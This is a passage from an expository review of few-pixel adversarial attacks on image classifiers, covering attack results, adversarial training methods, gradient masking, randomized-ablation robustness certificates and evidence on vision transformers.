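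On ordinary networks, GRS gains only 0 to 3 percentage points over Sparse-RS, and each of its steps takes about three times as much computation. Random swaps are therefore nearly as effective as guided ones on these networks, provided the attacker keeps the swaps that help. The main practical advantage of GRS is over the combined test, sparse-AutoAttack. GRS came within one percentage point of it or beat it in 17 of 18 main comparisons, with less than half the maximum computation.

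On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's robust accuracy under Sparse-RS falls from 22.0% with three changed pixels to 6.8% with five, 1.0% with eight and 0.1% with ten. Ten pixels are about 1% of the image, and a person would still easily recognise the object.

Changing twenty pixels, or 0.04% of an ImageNet photograph, can make ResNet-50 misclassify most photographs. The network must therefore respond strongly to some fine-grained patterns. It could still use recognisable features such as ears and wheels, because an attacker only has to find pixel changes that outweigh them.

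### Training against few-pixel attacks

In 2016, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found that adversarial training with their own attack improved resistance by only 1% to 2%. Zhong and Liu did much better by running 20 steps of sparse PGD on every batch of training images. Their sAT method trains the network on the altered images, while their sTRADES method trains it to classify the original images correctly and give similar outputs for the altered ones. Changing 120 pixels during training worked best to prepare a CIFAR-10 network for attacks on 20 pixels.

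The next table shows what this resistance costs. Robust accuracy is under sparse-AutoAttack, and ImageNet-100 is a version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.9% | 20 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | sAT | 84.5% | 20 | 36.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | sTRADES | 89.8% | 20 | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 74.3% | 10 | 0.1% |
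| CIFAR-100 | sTRADES | 70.9% | 10 | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 83.0% | 200 | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | sAT | 86.2% | 200 | 61.2% |

On CIFAR-10, sTRADES lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four percentage points and sAT by about nine. On ImageNet-100, the resistant network correctly classified 16 more of the 500 unaltered test photographs than the ordinary network. With so few photographs, the difference could be chance, but there is no sign of a large drop in accuracy. On a set of traffic signs, switching from ordinary training to sAT lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.9% to 99.8% and raised robust accuracy against 600 changed pixels from 0.3% to 85.4%.

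Resistance to other kinds of attack carries over only partly to attacks that change a few pixels. Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against small changes to every pixel. With 20 pixels changed, their robust accuracy was 5% to 7%. Networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length reached 5% to 14%. The best of the three kinds, at about 17%, was trained against changes with a limited total size over all values. This limit is the most similar to a limit on the number of changed pixels, because an attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels.

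The resistance is also partly specific to attacks on scattered pixels. When the attacker could change one 5-by-5-pixel patch, the sTRADES network's robust accuracy was only 26.7%. Training against patches instead raised it to 55.9%.

The gap between sparse PGD and Sparse-RS in the earlier table shows that such training can easily make a network look more robust than it is. The sAT network, trained against sparse PGD, withstands 20-pixel versions of that attack on 75% of images, but Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, lowers this to 35.2%. Training made the network resistant to sparse PGD in particular. Its gradients point the wrong way, with a correlation of −0.29 between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel, a problem researchers call gradient masking. The remaining figures are also upper limits on robust accuracy. A longer run of an earlier version of GRS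 lowered the figure for the sTRADES network from 58.0% to 55.3%.

Even 20 attack steps per batch make training slow, but cutting them to one can greatly reduce robustness. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that using one-step attacks lowered robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

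The failed sAT network classified 77.5% of unaltered test images correctly but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, even though the attack should make images harder to classify. One possible explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to choose which pixels to alter, so the choice can reveal the label, much as the choice of visible pixels may have done in the experiment by Carter and colleagues. The network could then have learned to infer the label from the altered pixels, which would be an extreme case of relying on surface statistics.

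Zhong and colleagues trace the failure to the one-step attack's choice of pixel positions. Weaker changes at the same positions did not fool the network, but sparse-AutoAttack fooled it by changing very different pixels. They also show that the training loss is less smooth for few-pixel attacks than for other kinds, because a small change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful. They smooth the loss with soft labels and a training objective like that of sTRADES, which prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to 20-step training.

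### A guarantee from random subsets of pixels

A classifier that survives one attack may still fail against a better search. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built classifiers with a robustness guarantee that holds whatever colours the attacker chooses. Randomized ablation makes many copies of an image and hides all but s randomly chosen pixels in each. A network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes becomes the label.

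A changed pixel can affect a vote only if it is one of the s visible pixels in that copy. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes k of them, the share of copies that contain at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s)/C(d, s),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels out of d. All other copies look exactly as they did before the attack, so no class can lose more than a share Δ of the votes. A class that starts with a share p is certain to win if

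p − Δ > 1/2.

If an image has ten pixels and each copy shows two of them, there are 45 possible pairs. Each pixel appears in nine pairs, so changing one pixel gives Δ = 9/45 = 0.2. A class with 75% of the votes keeps at least 55% and still wins. If two pixels change, 17 pairs contain at least one of them, which gives Δ = 17/45 ≈ 0.38. The class might then keep only 37% of the votes, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the label may well stay the same.

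On MNIST, Levine and Feizi showed the network 45 of the 784 pixels at a time. The classifier was right about 97% of the time, and for more than half of the test images they could guarantee the label against any change to eight pixels. For eight pixels Δ is 0.38, so the right class needs about 88% of the votes. For twelve pixels Δ is above one half, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label. Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ but also lowers accuracy, which fell to about 32% with five visible pixels.

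In practice the classifier samples the copies instead of using every possible subset, so the guarantee holds with a very high probability that the user can set. To let the network distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one, Levine and Feizi entered each brightness together with its opposite, so that white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and a hidden pixel is (0, 0).

The median guarantee on ImageNet was 16 pixels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to a classifier's few highest-ranked answers, with a guarantee close to the strongest possible. For 69.2% of ImageNet test images, the method guaranteed that the right class would stay among the top three after any change to five pixels. This is easier than keeping the right class in first place, so the figure is not comparable with the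 robust accuracies above.

### Transformers and a review of one-pixel studies

A standard vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes information between the patches. A changed pixel starts out in a single patch, whereas in a convolutional network it falls under many overlapping windows. This could make transformers harder to fool with a few pixels, or it might make no difference once the patches exchange information.

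The GRS experiments include XCiT-S12, a transformer adversarially trained against small changes to every pixel. With 50 changed pixels on ImageNet, its robust accuracy under GRS was 26.4%, compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for three convolutional networks trained in the same general way. With 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, a version of XCiT reached 8.5%, compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for four convolutional networks.

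This is some evidence in favour of transformers, but it covers only one design. The networks came from different research groups with different training recipes, which could account for the gap, and the comparison has no transformer with ordinary training. A purely random search also overstates the transformer's robustness. With 100 changed pixels on ImageNet, the transformer kept 34.0% robust accuracy under Sparse-RS but only 14.5% under GRS, so much of its apparent resistance came from the difficulty of finding the right pixels. When Gupta and colleagues built images from a black background, a different transformer was the easiest network to fool.

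Transformers are also a gap in the research on single-pixel attacks. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to February 2026 in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, and they list analysing weaknesses specific to transformers as a priority for future research. Whether cutting images into patches offers any protection therefore remains an open question. They also found that many of the studies used narrow or toy datasets and that the studies measured success inconsistently.

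In their review, Morshed and colleagues say one-pixel attacks can "reliably" cause confident errors, but Su and colleagues succeeded on only 22% to 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 16% of ImageNet photographs. Morshed and colleagues also report finding 3,113 records in Google Scholar, 657 in Scopus and 159 in Web of Science, and removing 3,647 as duplicates. If each database lists a study only once, there can be at most 816 duplicates. Their search required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", so it could easily miss work on slightly larger pixel budgets, which includes the strongest attacks and defences.

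### Whether resistant networks use more recognisable features

A network could become resistant to changed pixels by relying more on features such as ears and wheels, which a few changed pixels cannot remove. A simpler way would be for its first layers to learn to replace each isolated extreme pixel with something like the average of its neighbours. That would remove most of the changed pixels, and the network could go on classifying by fur texture or background colour.

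Randomized ablation shows that even guaranteed resistance to attack does not require recognisable parts of an image, because its classifier receives only a few scattered pixels at a time. On MNIST, 45 pixels may still trace the stroke of a digit, but they show much less of a photograph. Even so, Carter and colleagues' networks correctly labelled about half of CIFAR-10 images from a random 5% of each image's pixels.

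Zhong and Liu come closest to direct evidence on trained networks by looking at where the successful changes fall. In their examples, the pixels that fool the sAT network lie mostly on the foreground object, unlike those that fool an ordinary network. They consider this natural because the foreground holds most of a picture's meaning.

This would be expected if training had shifted the network's focus to the object, but they judged a small number of pictures by eye. A firmer test would outline the object in each picture and compare the share of changed pixels inside the outline with the share of the picture that the object covers. The pattern could also arise because specks stand out on a plain background. A network that had learned to ignore obvious specks would be easier to fool in busy areas, which are often on the object. Even if a pixel matters because it lies on a cat, the network may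 be responding to the texture of the fur rather than the shape of the ear.

Sensible-looking mistakes by a resistant network would not show that it had learned better features either, because an ordinary network can evidently make them without any special training. In Zhong and Liu's examples from an ordinary ResNet-34, altering pixels changed the label from cock to hen, from loggerhead to leatherback turtle and from lorikeet to macaw. All the labels in these examples are also animals, so a confusion between two animals is less informative.

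Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack that changes a small number of groups of neighbouring pixels and keeps the changes weak. They report that, against adversarially trained networks, it replaces key regions of the object with features of the target class in a way people can interpret. If a network changes its classification only when a picture gains recognisable parts of another object, it probably depends on such parts.

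The design of the attack accounts for some of this, because changing neighbouring pixels together favours coherent shapes over scattered specks. A fair test would therefore use the same grouped attack on resistant and ordinary networks, and have people name what they see without knowing which network is which. The result would also be weak evidence about isolated pixels. A network may classify an image as a bird after a small, smooth change only if the change adds a convincing beak, but still be fooled by 20 conspicuous pixels, as the low scores of most adversarially trained networks in the 20-pixel tests suggest.

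Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, describe an attack that works through an image's pixels in order of importance, using the gradients of a second network to set the order. An adversarially trained second network gave a better order than an ordinary one, and a better order than random. Wang and colleagues explain that adversarially trained networks emphasise the edges and textures of objects over accidental features of the background. This emphasis is compatible with reliance on either recognisable features or pixel statistics, because an edge may belong to a feature such as an ear, while sceptics regard texture as a surface statistic.

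The tests that Burgert and colleagues used on other networks could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train an ordinary network and an sTRADES network of the same design on the same photographs, then measure how much accuracy each loses when the pieces of an image are shuffled and when a filter smooths away its texture. If the sTRADES network resists attacks because it relies on recognisable parts, it should lose less accuracy than the ordinary one from smoothing and more from shuffling pieces smaller than those parts. If it resists them by filtering out specks, the two networks should respond to shuffling in much the same way.
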